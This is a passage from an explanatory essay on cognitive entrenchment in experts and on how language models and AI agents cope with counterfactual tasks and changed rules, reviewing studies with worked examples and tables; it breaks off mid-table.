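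A researcher can avoid much of the problem by choosing the experts on some basis other than the scores under study. Thompson and colleagues used the number of games played, and Lang and Bliese looked at mental ability. Choosing the people with the best scores just before the change is the worst option, and a growth model can increase the error. If someone gets 6 lucky points in the last of three blocks, a straight line fitted to that person's scores makes the forecast for the fourth block 8 points too high, and all 8 points then appear as part of the loss at the change.

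However, neither regression to the mean nor skill that fades equally for everyone can explain a reversal. Regression pulls the best and the worst towards the same average, but unless r is negative, it cannot make the former leaders as a group score below the former stragglers.

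## The theory of cognitive entrenchment, 2010 to 2026

By 2010 researchers had several examples of knowledge hindering experts, but no general account of which experts were most at risk. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, the management scholar Erik Dane (2010) proposed that the risk depends on cognitive entrenchment, which he defined as "a high level of stability in one's domain schemas". Sternberg also wrote of "entrenched" perspectives, but Dane treated entrenchment as something that can differ between equally expert people.

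The paper is theoretical, and in it Dane drew on other people's results and reported no new experiment. *Cognitive entrenchment*, an entry in an online collection of concepts, nevertheless credits him with having "demonstrated" that experts often do worse than novices on tasks in their own field that need flexible thinking. Dane's emphasis was more hopeful. Earlier research suggested that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise, but he argued that experts can avoid much of that loss.

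### How a schema could become a trap

In *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, Trinh (2019) summarises the theory as a process in which people's schemas grow larger, more detailed, more accurate and more interconnected as they learn a domain, and repeated use then makes the schemas stable. Dane himself is more careful about the cause, writing that stability may come "at least in part" from how often experts draw on their schemas (quoted in *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty*, 2021).

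This resembles Sternberg's explanation of the bridge result, that the experts had more to rethink, but the amount a person knows is different from how stable that knowledge is. Suppose a person knows five facts about a domain, each connected to all the others. If one fact changes, the person has four connections to check. Someone who knows forty such facts has 39 to check. Two experts who know the same forty facts have the same amount to check, but one may do it readily while the other, who is entrenched, keeps using the old connections.

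Dane discusses flexibility in solving problems, adapting to change and producing new ideas. Helen, a hypothetical tax adviser, could have trouble with all three. She works in a country where a business can deduct the full cost of a machine in the year it buys it, and most of her advice is about whether to buy in December and deduct the cost this year or wait until January and deduct it next year. When a client is short of cash, she may treat this as another question about timing and never ask whether he needs the machine. If a new law spreads the deduction over ten years, the date matters much less, but she may go on sorting her clients by when they plan to buy. When she tries to think of something original, she may find cleverer ways to time purchases and overlook leasing.

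Helen could give the same bad advice for other reasons. She might understand the new law and still type the full cost into this year's return out of habit. This would be a proceduralised routine, and she would probably catch the mistake on rereading. Or she might know that her advice is out of date but dread redoing two hundred files, a reluctance that a bonus might overcome. If her schema is entrenched, though, she can reread the return slowly, badly want to get it right, and still build her advice around the date.

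Writers on entrenchment often fail to distinguish between being unable to change and being unwilling to. *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty*, in its account of Dane's theory, includes unwillingness to change course and reluctance to accept criticism among the forms that inflexibility may take. In a later essay, *Changing the tune of academic writing*, Dane blames institutional pressures for entrenching academics in a stilted style. But a professor who writes stiffly because journals reward it may be able to write another way.

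### The studies behind the theory

Dane cites Frensch and Sternberg's bridge experiment and the 1991 tax study by Marchant and colleagues to support the claim that experts have trouble taking in new rules. Neither is ideal evidence, since the bridge experts recovered and no rule changed in the tax study.

Other sources, including Camerer and colleagues (1989) and Hinds (1999), concern the difficulty experts have in seeing how novices approach a problem. This difficulty can limit a teacher, but it has little to do with changed rules. A grandmaster who cannot imagine what a beginner finds hard might still adjust quickly to a new rule.

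### Two advisers with equal skill

Dane's more original proposal is that entrenchment depends on the task environment and on where experts direct their attention, as well as on expertise. Experts whose work keeps changing have to keep revising their schemas, which should keep those schemas from becoming fixed. Attending to tasks outside their domain should also reduce entrenchment by exposing experts to other ways of seeing things.

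Suppose the rules Helen works with have not changed in fifteen years. Her colleague Omar advises on research credits, whose rules the legislature rewrites every year. They have the same number of years of experience, and both score 80 out of 100 on hard cases under current law. The government then replaces both sets of rules with new ones that are equally unfamiliar and difficult.

The theory predicts that Helen will lose more points than Omar and take longer to recover. It also predicts that, even before the reform, Omar will be better at finding unusual solutions and new ideas. It doesn't predict how large these differences will be. If Helen fell to 50 and Omar to 65, a novice who fell from 40 to 32 would still be behind both of them, so Helen can be badly entrenched and still outscore a novice.

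This comparison avoids most of the measurement problems in comparing experts with novices. Because Helen and Omar start from the same score, absolute and proportional loss must rank them in the same order, and both can fall equally far before reaching the level of guessing. If the test is equally reliable for both, regression to the mean should affect them about equally.

To test the theory's claim about attention, a researcher could compare Helen with an equally skilled adviser in the same stable speciality who spends a day a week teaching history. The adviser who teaches should lose less when the law changes. But teaching also takes time away from tax practice, so a study that didn't match advisers on skill might find only that the less practised ones had less to lose.

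Even if Omar did clearly better, there would be some doubt about why. He has had fifteen chances to practise learning a new law and may have become good at it. He may know which paragraphs to read first and which old assumptions to check. People who enjoy change may also choose specialities like his. Either explanation could produce the predicted result even if the two advisers' schemas were equally stable before the reform.

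The early evidence only partly fits the theory's claim about environments. Bridge has fixed rules, so its experts should be prone to entrenchment. Tax practitioners should be less prone because tax laws keep changing, yet a well-practised rule seems to have misled the more experienced ones in 1991. A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that this particular rule may have been stable for years while the tax code around it changed. In that case, researchers need to measure how often the relevant rule has changed, not how often rules change across the whole profession.

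### A survey of 57 health workers

Trinh wrote in 2019 that no study had tested Dane's two remedies or quantified entrenchment in organisations. Trinh's study looked for a different reason why some experts are less flexible than others. People widely regarded as experts are under pressure to look competent, so they may avoid anything they could fail at. Trinh proposed that this pressure gives experts a strong wish to show competence, called a performance goal. Trinh expected learning goals and humility to protect them.

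Staff at a large health services organisation in the American Midwest rated their own expertise, adaptability, humility and goals, and their colleagues rated them on everything except goals. Trinh excluded people who had only one rater or whose raters disagreed too much, which left 57 people and 118 raters. The table shows how much each measure of flexibility changed for one extra point of expertise on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for sex.

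| | Learning flexibility (0 to 1) | Adaptability, own rating (1 to 7) | Adaptability, colleagues' rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise, own rating | −0.07 | +0.36 | −0.08 |
| Expertise, colleagues' rating | +0.03 | −0.12 | +0.80 |

Of these six results, only the two large positive ones and the −0.07 were statistically significant. In both positive results, the same people rated expertise and adaptability. Staff and their colleagues barely agreed about who was an expert (a correlation of 0.10) or who was adaptable (0.06). The ratings therefore seem to reflect people's general impressions of themselves or each other at least as much as any skill at adapting.

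The −0.07 looks more like support for the idea that expertise costs flexibility, because learning flexibility is not a simple rating. Staff ranked four ways of approaching a situation, such as relying on feelings or analysing, for each of eight situations. The score is

learning flexibility = 1 − W, where W = (12S − 19,200) / 3,840

S is the sum of the squares of four totals, one for each approach, and each total is the sum of the eight ranks that approach received. Someone who gives the same ranking every time has totals of 8, 16, 24 and 32, so W is 1 and the flexibility score is 0. Someone whose totals are all 20 has a flexibility score of 1.

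This scoring rewards variety, whether or not the variety is sensible. A person who ranked the approaches at random would score 0.875 on average, well above the staff's average of 0.68. Experts may score lower because they have found an approach that suits most situations. Saying that one varies one's approach between situations is also not the same as coping with a new rule.

People who rated their expertise highly tended to have stronger performance goals, which were associated with lower self-rated adaptability (an indirect effect of −0.09, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.22 to −0.02) but higher adaptability as rated by colleagues (+0.10, from 0.03 to 0.24). Learning goals altered the pattern in one of the six models that included them, and humility did so in five of twelve. At the 10% level, about two of these 18 tests would show such an effect by chance.

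Trinh found that humility was the more consistent protection and suggests that managers build it into their organisations' values. The data only weakly support this advice, because colleagues' ratings of humility and adaptability had a correlation of 0.91, so the raters hardly distinguished between the two. Trinh calls the study exploratory, which seems right. It did not include a rule change or measure how stable anybody's schemas were, so it provides little evidence for or against Dane's theory.

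### Decision makers, mathematicians and bank boards

In *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2018) had experienced decision makers think aloud while solving problems in a laboratory. Some problems were well structured, like calculating a routine deduction, and others were ill structured, like advising on a law that no court has yet interpreted. Better performance was associated with fast, semi-automatic thinking on the well-structured problems and slower deliberation on the ill-structured ones.

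Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni define cognitive flexibility as the ability to match the type of thinking to the type of problem. People must first recognise what sort of problem they face and then consider more than one possibility. The result suggests that experts benefit from keeping their routines and learning when to set them aside. This is useful advice for Helen if her trouble is a routine, but slowing down helps less if her schema is wrong. Because all the participants were experienced, the study cannot show whether experience made them more or less flexible.

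A better test would vary both people's expertise and the stability of their environment. Two studies come close, using events outside the laboratory.

After the collapse of the Soviet Union, new knowledge reached some fields of theoretical mathematics much faster than others. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili used this difference in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* to compare specialists, who work in one narrow area, with generalists, who spread similar experience across several. Generalists performed best where the pace of change was slower, but specialists gained the advantage where it sped up and also became more desirable as collaborators.

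The finding that expertise paid off more in a changing environment fits Dane's theory less well than it first appears. He proposes that such an environment loosens schemas over time, so specialists who had built up their knowledge in a slower field should have been the most entrenched when the shock came, yet they gained from it. Teodoridis and colleagues have a simpler explanation, which is that deep knowledge of a field makes it easier to absorb and use new results in it. The new results also gave the mathematicians much more to work with while leaving the old theorems true, whereas a deep rule change makes some existing knowledge useless.

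In the other study, *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik predicted that a higher proportion of bankers on a bank's board would do more harm when decisions were more uncertain, for instance because the bank was growing fast or its market was hard to predict. They followed more than 1,300 American community banks over 17 years. Banks were more likely to fail if banking experts dominated their boards, according to IESE Business School (2016).

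A board's proportion of experts is different from its variety of professions. LSE's *Experts on corporate boards* illustrates this by comparing a board of five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians with one of two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians. The boards are equally diverse, but the first has more than twice as many banking experts. This rules out the explanation that expert-heavy boards fail only because they lack variety.

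According to European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making*, Almandoz has suggested cognitive entrenchment as a possible cause. The study did not measure entrenchment, and a board can go wrong in ways that an individual cannot. Bankers on a board may defer to one another, or the other directors may stop asking questions when many bankers are present. A bank that expects trouble might also recruit more bankers to its board, although following the same banks for years makes this easier to check.

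The prediction about uncertainty also seems to conflict with Dane's, because he expects a changing environment to protect experts, while Almandoz and Tilcsik expect an unpredictable market to make them more dangerous. Both could be right if the timing differs. Years of change may keep schemas flexible, but a sudden change does the most damage to people whose schemas are already rigid. To test the theory, researchers would need to know how stable an expert's environment used to be as well as how much it is changing now. Neither the data on mathematicians nor the data on banks combine individual experts, a known history of rule changes and a new rule that affects everyone equally.

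### Explaining inflexibility by inflexibility

The football manager José Mourinho won 25 titles and then, according to many commentators, fell behind younger rivals. *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty* reports that some commentators attributed his decline to cognitive entrenchment, saying he had kept to outdated methods. Their evidence that he was entrenched is mostly that he kept to his methods and stopped winning, so the explanation is circular. He may also have stopped winning because his rivals copied what was good in his methods or had better players.

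There is a serious objection to how people often use the term "entrenchment". If the only evidence that experts are entrenched is the inflexibility that entrenchment is supposed to explain, no result could count against the explanation, because any expert who adapts would be classed as not entrenched.

Dane's theory can avoid circularity if researchers use its two moderators to make predictions in advance. They can look up how often Helen's and Omar's rules have changed, and ask how the two spend their time, before knowing how either will cope with the reform. If advisers from stable specialities lost no more than equally skilled advisers from changing ones, that would count against the theory. It is therefore testable in principle, although studies like Trinh's have hardly begun to test it. Explaining Mourinho's decline by saying that he must have given too little attention to life outside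 football is still circular, because it infers the inattention from the decline it is meant to explain.

The theory also leaves open why people stick to what they know. *A Perceived Zone of Certainty and Uncertainty* proposes that they do so because they feel certain of the outcome and want to stay comfortable, which need not involve stable schemas. A student who stays on a degree course despite repeated failures, for example, is unlikely to be doing so because of too much expertise. A weakness of this proposal is that comfort is as easy to infer after the fact as entrenchment is.

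Evidence on how experts respond to criticism suggests that motives matter. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes six studies, using data that included finance chiefs' stock market forecasts and baseball umpires' calls. After learning that they had been wrong, experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions. If experts were only following a stable schema, we would expect them to carry on much as before. If they become overconfident instead, there is probably another cause, such as a wish to protect their reputation.

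Sometimes the expert who refuses to change is right. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Resisting change even in the face of negative news* describes a study by Bradley Staats, Diwas KC and Francesca Gino of 146,998 procedures in which 399 Pennsylvania cardiologists put stents, small mesh tubes, into patients. After American regulators gave bad news about stents that release a drug, experienced cardiologists were more likely than their less experienced peers to go on using them, according to Emory University's *The impact of behavioral bias on decision-making*. (Researchers have challenged data in several of Gino's other papers. Many Co-Authors, a project that records who collected the data for her joint work, has a page on this one.)

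This could be entrenchment. But Rice Business, summarising research by Ajay Kalra, Shibo Li and Wei Zhang, interprets similar behaviour more favourably, saying that ambiguous bad news about a drug affects specialist physicians less because they are better at judging the quality of the information. Researchers cannot separate stubbornness from good judgement just by counting how many doctors change their practice. They also need to know which choice was better for each patient, given what the doctor knew at the time.

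Researchers could measure schema stability directly by asking tax advisers to rate how closely related each pair of twenty tax concepts is (190 ratings), then asking them again six months later, before any reform. The closer the two sets of ratings, the more stable the schema. Careless advisers would look flexible because their ratings would vary, so researchers would need to compare only advisers of equal skill and check that their ratings made sense. If the theory is right, the advisers with the steadiest ratings should lose the most when the law changes.

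## Language models told that a rule has changed, 2022 to 2026

Language models are easier to study than people. No two tax advisers are exactly equal in skill, and anyone who takes the same test twice remembers some of it. A researcher can give one model a thousand problems under the usual rule and a thousand under a new one, each in a fresh conversation, so that fatigue and practice don't affect the results.

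In most of these tests, researchers take a task that models already do well, change one rule and state the new rule in the prompt (the text the model receives). They then compare the model's score with its score on the ordinary version. Researchers often call the altered version a counterfactual task.

### Adding before multiplying

By the usual convention, 2 + 3 × 4 is 14, because multiplication comes first. If the prompt says that addition comes first in this exercise, the answer is 5 × 4 = 20. The model still does one addition and one multiplication, but in the opposite order, so this is a small deep change.

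Wrong answers can show which rule a model used. If a model is told to add before multiplying and answers 14 to 2 + 3 × 4, it has almost certainly used the old rule. If it answers 21, it has probably followed the new rule and made a mistake in the multiplication. Problems such as (2 + 3) × 4 can't show the difference because the answer is 20 under either rule, so a test full of them would make a model that ignored the new rule look adaptable.

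Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 ordinary problems but only 60 of 100 altered ones. If most of its 40 errors on the altered problems are the answers the old rule would give, it failed to adopt the new rule. If most are slips, the altered problems were harder for it. Many studies report little more than the two scores, which are the same in both cases.

### Base nine, and larger models that did worse

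In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven counterfactual tasks. One was two-digit addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 and 5 make one nine with three left over. OpenAI's GPT-4, when told to think step by step, got 98% of sums right in base 10 but only 39% in base 9.

GPT-4 had mostly understood the instruction. In a separate check, it gave the correct next number 90% of the time in base 9. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised its score on the sums to 88%, so it had much of the ability already, but the instruction alone had not brought it out. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. Familiarity with the new rule seems to have mattered more than its similarity to the old one.

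In the spatial task, models had to turn compass directions into coordinates for three objects, sometimes with the compass rotated by 180 degrees. With step-by-step prompting, the rotation reversed the ranking of two models: GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, while that of PaLM-2, a Google model, rose from 84% to 91%. GPT-4 gave the rotated directions perfectly when asked for them alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models may have seen different coordinate systems in training. On most of their tasks, though, the models that did best under the ordinary rules also did best under the altered ones.

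*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winners, from 99 entries, of a 2022 contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Redefine, the winning task closest to a rule change, included prompts that redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, with a choice of 4 or 3. The smallest model in every family scored above chance, but in over half the families the largest scored at chance or below. The small models were not necessarily better at interpreting the instruction. A model that has learned little about π might pick 4 just because 462 is in the prompt, much as people who knew little about baseball were not misled by Wiley's phrases.

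Some of these trends turned upward in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested versions of PaLM, an earlier Google model, with up to 540 billion weights. Training the largest took about five times as much computation as training any model in the contest. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four, including Redefine. Adding one solved example to the prompt flattened the decline on Redefine.

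Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier wrong task, such as recalling the usual value of π. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the wrong one, and the largest models can ignore the wrong one. They call this explanation speculative. On several of the tasks where performance recovered, the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

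A larger model is also a poor substitute for an expert. It tends to be better at almost everything, including following instructions, so comparing it with a smaller model is more like Lang and Bliese's comparison of people with higher and lower general ability.

### Two sizes of mathematics model

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two models from the same family, with about 7 billion (7B) and 3 billion (3B) weights. They had trained both further on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely.

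| | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| Problems with an altered rule | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| Absolute loss | 33.6 points | 28.2 points |
| Proportional loss | 45% | 44% |

The larger model lost more points than the smaller one but almost exactly the same share of its score, and it still scored higher. The problems have open-ended answers, so guessing would score close to zero and these shares need no correction for chance. We would expect this pattern if the new rules made the same fraction of each model's skill useless, and it gives no sign that the more skilled model was more rigid.

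The size of the drop is less certain, because Chen and colleagues altered only some of the ordinary problems and do not report a separate score for the original versions of those problems. If those problems were harder than average, their difficulty explains part of the drop, not the rule change.

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented the new rules and wrote the solutions. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable. Flaws at that rate might account for several points of the loss, but hardly for thirty. However, neither criterion covers whether Gemini's answers were right. In one published example, a car travels 120 km in 2 hours and the new rule defines speed as time divided by distance. The official answer is 1/60 km/h, but the unit should be hours per kilometre.

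Another example concerns the number of divisors of 12. The usual method writes 12 as 2² × 3¹, adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The new rule adds the results instead, which gives 5, but the model still answered 6. It broke the instruction, but 12 does have six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). A careful student might also object to answering 5, because the number of divisors is not a convention that people could have chosen differently, as the order of operations is.

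In a third example, subtraction comes before multiplication, and the model must evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0. Under the new rule, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, and got 1. Chen and colleagues call this "definitive evidence" that the model recites instead of reasoning, which is too strong. The examples show that the model sometimes follows the old rule, but they do not count how many of its errors were of this kind.

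### A shootout in which misses score

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) used a task so simple that its difficulty should hardly matter. Two football teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. The researchers then varied the symbols, the actions and the rules separately. They tested fourteen models 100 times on each version. Two were reasoning models, trained to write out long chains of working before they answer, and the researchers grouped the rest by price.

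| Version | Kind of change | Cheaper models | More expensive models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shootout | None | 98.8% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Goals earn ice cream | Surface | 98.8% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Goals earn cars | Surface | 99.0% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Teams shoot the net at the ball | Surface | 98.4% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Lowest score wins | Deep | 99.2% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Misses score instead of hits | Deep | 95.6% | 84.6% | 100% |
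| Misses score, and teams shoot the net at the ball | Both | 96.4% | 83.1% | 100% |

Surface changes barely hurt performance, which fits the bridge experiment. Two of the deep changes, "misses score" and "lowest score wins", always give the same winner. Each team takes five shots, so the team with the most misses also has the fewest hits. Yet the more expensive models did about six points worse on "misses score". Perhaps under "lowest score wins" they could count goals as usual and reverse the result once at the end, while "misses score" gave them ten chances to count a shot the usual way by mistake.

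A model that ignored the new rule would still be right whenever the teams tied. If each shot is equally likely to hit or miss, the teams tie in 252 of every 1,024 matches, or about 25%. Even the weakest model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, did better than this. It was right 48% of the time when misses scored, down from 81% on the ordinary game. Its fall accounts for about half of the average fall among the more expensive models.

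The strongest models mostly lost the least, the opposite of the bridge result. Every model with a perfect score on the ordinary shootout lost at most four percentage points when misses scored. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which got 78% when the lowest score won and 100% on every other version.

Albright and colleagues could not show that the errors came from knowledge of real football. They found that models were less certain when they were wrong, but that would also be true of ordinary slips. Counting which team was named in each wrong answer could help to settle the question. If old knowledge caused the errors, it should mostly be the team that would have won a normal shootout.

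Albright and colleagues also tried giving the models three solved examples, which had helped GPT-4 a lot in base 9. But here the average score fell from 91% to 78% when misses scored. It also fell from 96% to 85% on the ordinary game, so the fall was not specific to the new rule. They had drawn the questions for this version from the half that models found hardest, which may explain some of the fall.

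### When the new premise contradicts a fact

A model told that misses score points has to replace only one rule, but a model told that Paris is in Italy also has to work out which other facts change. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) use this example and ask where the Eiffel Tower would be. To answer "Italy", a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. It can fail by ignoring the premise and answering "France". It can also apply a premise too broadly, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Canada after reading that New York is there.

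In their main test, Yamin and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model GPT-5 (Thinking), a premise and asked yes-or-no questions about causes. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 90% and 100% when the premise agreed with their stored knowledge, and between 60% and 75% when it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables. When the premise contradicted their stored knowledge, they scored around 50%, and their answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes the stored fact. Training GPT-4o further on 160 examples improved its scores on the contradictions only marginally.

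A score near 50% is barely above chance and much worse than the result in the shootout. The low score may be partly due to the questions, though. In one, the model is told that heavy rain makes deserts expand and has to say whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The intended answer is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But the premise doesn't change how heavy rain affects a cactus, so someone could sensibly answer no. The correct answer is much less debatable when the change is to a scoring rule.

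Yamin and colleagues point out that developers train models to stick to the facts, which probably makes false premises harder for them to accept. This may help when a user has a fact wrong, but not when the user wants to explore a hypothetical.

### Repeating the new rule, then using the old one

McKenzie and colleagues' explanation for results like Redefine is that a model has two sources of information, the associations stored in its weights and the instructions in its prompt. When they point to different answers, they compete. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If only two answers are in play, the chance of the one that follows the new rule is

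p = 1 / (1 + e^(s − c))

where s is how strongly the stored associations favour the old answer and c is how strongly the instruction favours the new one. The numbers below are invented, but they show how a larger model could do worse at first and then better.

| Model | Stored association (s) | Pull of the instruction (c) | Chance of following the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 | 73% |
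| Medium | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Large | 6 | 9 | 95% |

The large model has the strongest habit but is also the most likely to follow the new rule, so a strong habit does not by itself predict failure. Similarly, chess grandmasters knew the smothered mate best but were the least likely to miss the better mate.

The old and new rules can compete again at every step. If a model follows the new rule 95% of the time at each step and makes no other errors, it will solve 77% of five-step problems but only 36% of twenty-step ones. This may partly explain why rule changes did so much more damage in competition mathematics than in a ten-shot football match.

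If this account is right, models should sometimes state a new rule correctly and then go back to using the old one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases of this. In a version of Fibonacci's famous problem about breeding rabbits, the prompt described the rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number should stay the same. A reasoning model treated them as temporarily infertile and worked out the usual growing series. In another case, the prompt explicitly stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took this for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

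Jang and colleagues measured how often this happens by altering 84 mathematics problems and having another language model judge whether the early part of each solution reflected the new condition. On the problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, solutions by a reasoning model called QwQ-32B passed this check 82% of the time, but only 49% of those solutions reached the right answer. Misreading the condition cannot explain why solutions that passed the check still failed, though some of them probably contained ordinary mathematical mistakes, because the problems are difficult.

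Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the model's reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems. When reasoning models failed, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the attempt went on. Accuracy fell little until that share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. The veteran factory scheduler slipped back into old habits in much the same way. The measure is rough, though, because a correct solution to the altered problem may share many words with the original solution.

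Other failures seem to begin with a misreading. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reports that a plain instruction in the prompt substantially improved the performance of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Jang and colleagues' mathematics problems. An instruction at the start mainly affects how the model begins, so the model had probably misread the unusual conditions from the start. Such instructions were not enough to prevent errors later in the working.

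The competition account also predicts that removing familiar cues will help. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT received counterintuitive instructions, such as a rule that flipped what counted as true and false. It got 70% to 80% of the resulting true-or-false states right, compared with 50% for guessing and 0% for ignoring the rule. More often than not, it did better when invented words replaced ordinary ones. This surface change often made the deep change easier to follow, presumably because the invented words triggered fewer old associations.

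### Harder, or only unfamiliar?

A model can do badly on an altered task just because the task has become harder. Wu and colleagues accept that this is difficult to rule out. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. In another of their tasks, models had to name a given note of a well-known tune in an unfamiliar key. Musicians often find the note in the usual key first and then shift it, which adds a step.

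One way to check whether greater difficulty explains models' errors on altered problems is to make the altered problems easier than the originals. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, did this with a puzzle about a virus that infects a whole city in six days. In the original, the number of infected people doubles every day, so half the city is infected after five days. In the altered version, the number grows by the same amount every day, so half is infected after three. Across 50 puzzles of this kind, the average score of five models fell from 87% to 13%. Greater difficulty is a poor explanation for this drop, because people did better on the altered puzzles than on the originals, and about half of the models' errors, on average, followed the original method.

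Another set began with puzzles about people working together, where the number of workers affects how much they produce. In the altered puzzles, the people walk side by side instead, and five people cover no more distance than one. Human solvers again found the altered version easier.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 94.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 33.3% |
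| GLM-4 | 65.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude 3 | 62.0% | 22.0% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 50.7% | 34.7% |

The best and worst models on the original puzzles swapped places on the altered ones. GPT-4 and ChatGPT 3.5 scored too close together on the altered puzzles to rank, but Gemini fairly clearly fell from above ChatGPT 3.5 to below it.

These results probably overstate how badly models handle a clearly stated change. The altered puzzles included the new condition, but nothing warned the models that a familiar puzzle had changed. The human comparison is also weak because it relied on five researchers from the same laboratory, each of whom answered a fifth of the problems. In a third set, the altered puzzles involved overlapping distances and the researchers did worse on them too, so difficulty probably explains part of the models' drop there.

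A cleaner test would compare the changed rule with an equally difficult rule that has no familiar version. A researcher could invent two symbols, ⊕ for addition and ⊗ for multiplication, and specify that ⊕ is done first. If a model can solve 2 ⊕ 3 ⊗ 4 but fails at 2 + 3 × 4 when told to add first, the old convention is interfering. If it fails at both, the task is too hard or the instruction is unclear.

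*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) similarly gives models invented language rules, such as inserting extra, irrelevant verbs, that make a correct answer sound wrong. A model that only produced likely-sounding sentences should fail, and the paper argues that the results across many such rules are evidence of real abstraction.

### Has the drop shrunk?

On simple tasks, newer language models have lost less accuracy when a rule changes. In Wu and colleagues' addition tests, GPT-3.5 scored 99% in base 10 and 10% in base 9. Its successor, GPT-4, was no better in base 10 but scored 39% in base 9, so its loss was about 30 points smaller. In Albright and colleagues' later shootout tests, both reasoning models followed every altered rule without a mistake. The two studies used different tasks, however, and counting ten shots is easier than adding in base 9.

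Progress on other tests was slower. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did well when Ma and colleagues changed only the numbers in a puzzle, but averaged 10% when they changed the principle. On average, 82.5% of its errors repeated the answer to the original puzzle. In 2025, GPT-5 (Thinking) did no better than chance when Yamin and colleagues gave it contradictory premises.

All of these models are older than the strongest ones of autumn 2026, so their scores cannot show how large the drop is now. Testing newer models would take little work, because Wu and colleagues published their tasks and code. But those models may have trained on the published problems, and base 9 is not a new rule for a model that has practised it, so a fair test would need rules that nobody has published yet.

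## AI agents that must notice a rule change themselves, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. When researchers state a new rule in the prompt, a model only has to apply it. But an agent often is not told that a rule has changed, so it has to notice from its results that its old knowledge no longer works, and then find the new rule.

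An AI agent that isn't told about a rule change may blame bad luck and carry on as before, or it may realise that something has changed but settle on the wrong new rule. Psychologists have long studied this problem in people with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and the examiner changes the rule without telling them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test for AI agents. At first, two objects together activate a device. After the agent has succeeded several times, the rule changes so that a different object activates the device alone. An agent that notices the old pair has stopped working still has to search for the new object from scratch.

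### A key that stops working

A single failure rarely proves that a rule has changed. Suppose an agent opens chests with a key that works 80% of the time on a normal lock. On 5% of chests, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the key fails once, the agent must decide whether to try it again or switch to the hammer.

Out of 1,000 chests, 50 have a changed lock and 950 are normal. The key fails on all 50 changed locks and, by bad luck, on 190 of the normal ones. So after one failure the chance that the lock has changed is 50 in 240, or 21%. A second try fails on the same 50 and on 38 of the 190, which raises the chance to 50 in 88, or 57%. After a third failure it is 87%. In general, after k failures it is

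v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

where v is the share of locks that have changed. Statisticians call v the prior, the probability before any evidence comes in, and this way of updating it Bayesian.

If the agent has only one try left, the key has a 63% chance of working after one failure, and the hammer has a 21% chance. After two failures, the key's chance falls to 35% and the hammer's rises to 57%. The best plan is therefore to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

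How soon the agent should switch depends heavily on the prior. It should switch after the first failure if 30% of locks had changed, but wait for three failures if only 1% had. Someone who has relied on a very dependable rule should therefore take longer to give it up, and an observer could easily mistake this for rigidity.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, turned this example into a game for small language models. They trained the models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted player that tried the usual tool first and, after each failure, switched with exactly the probability the formula gives. This let them set the strength of the prior, which nobody can do with a commercial model. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each win.

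| Situation | Chance that the lock has changed | Models choosing the hammer, before reinforcement learning | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
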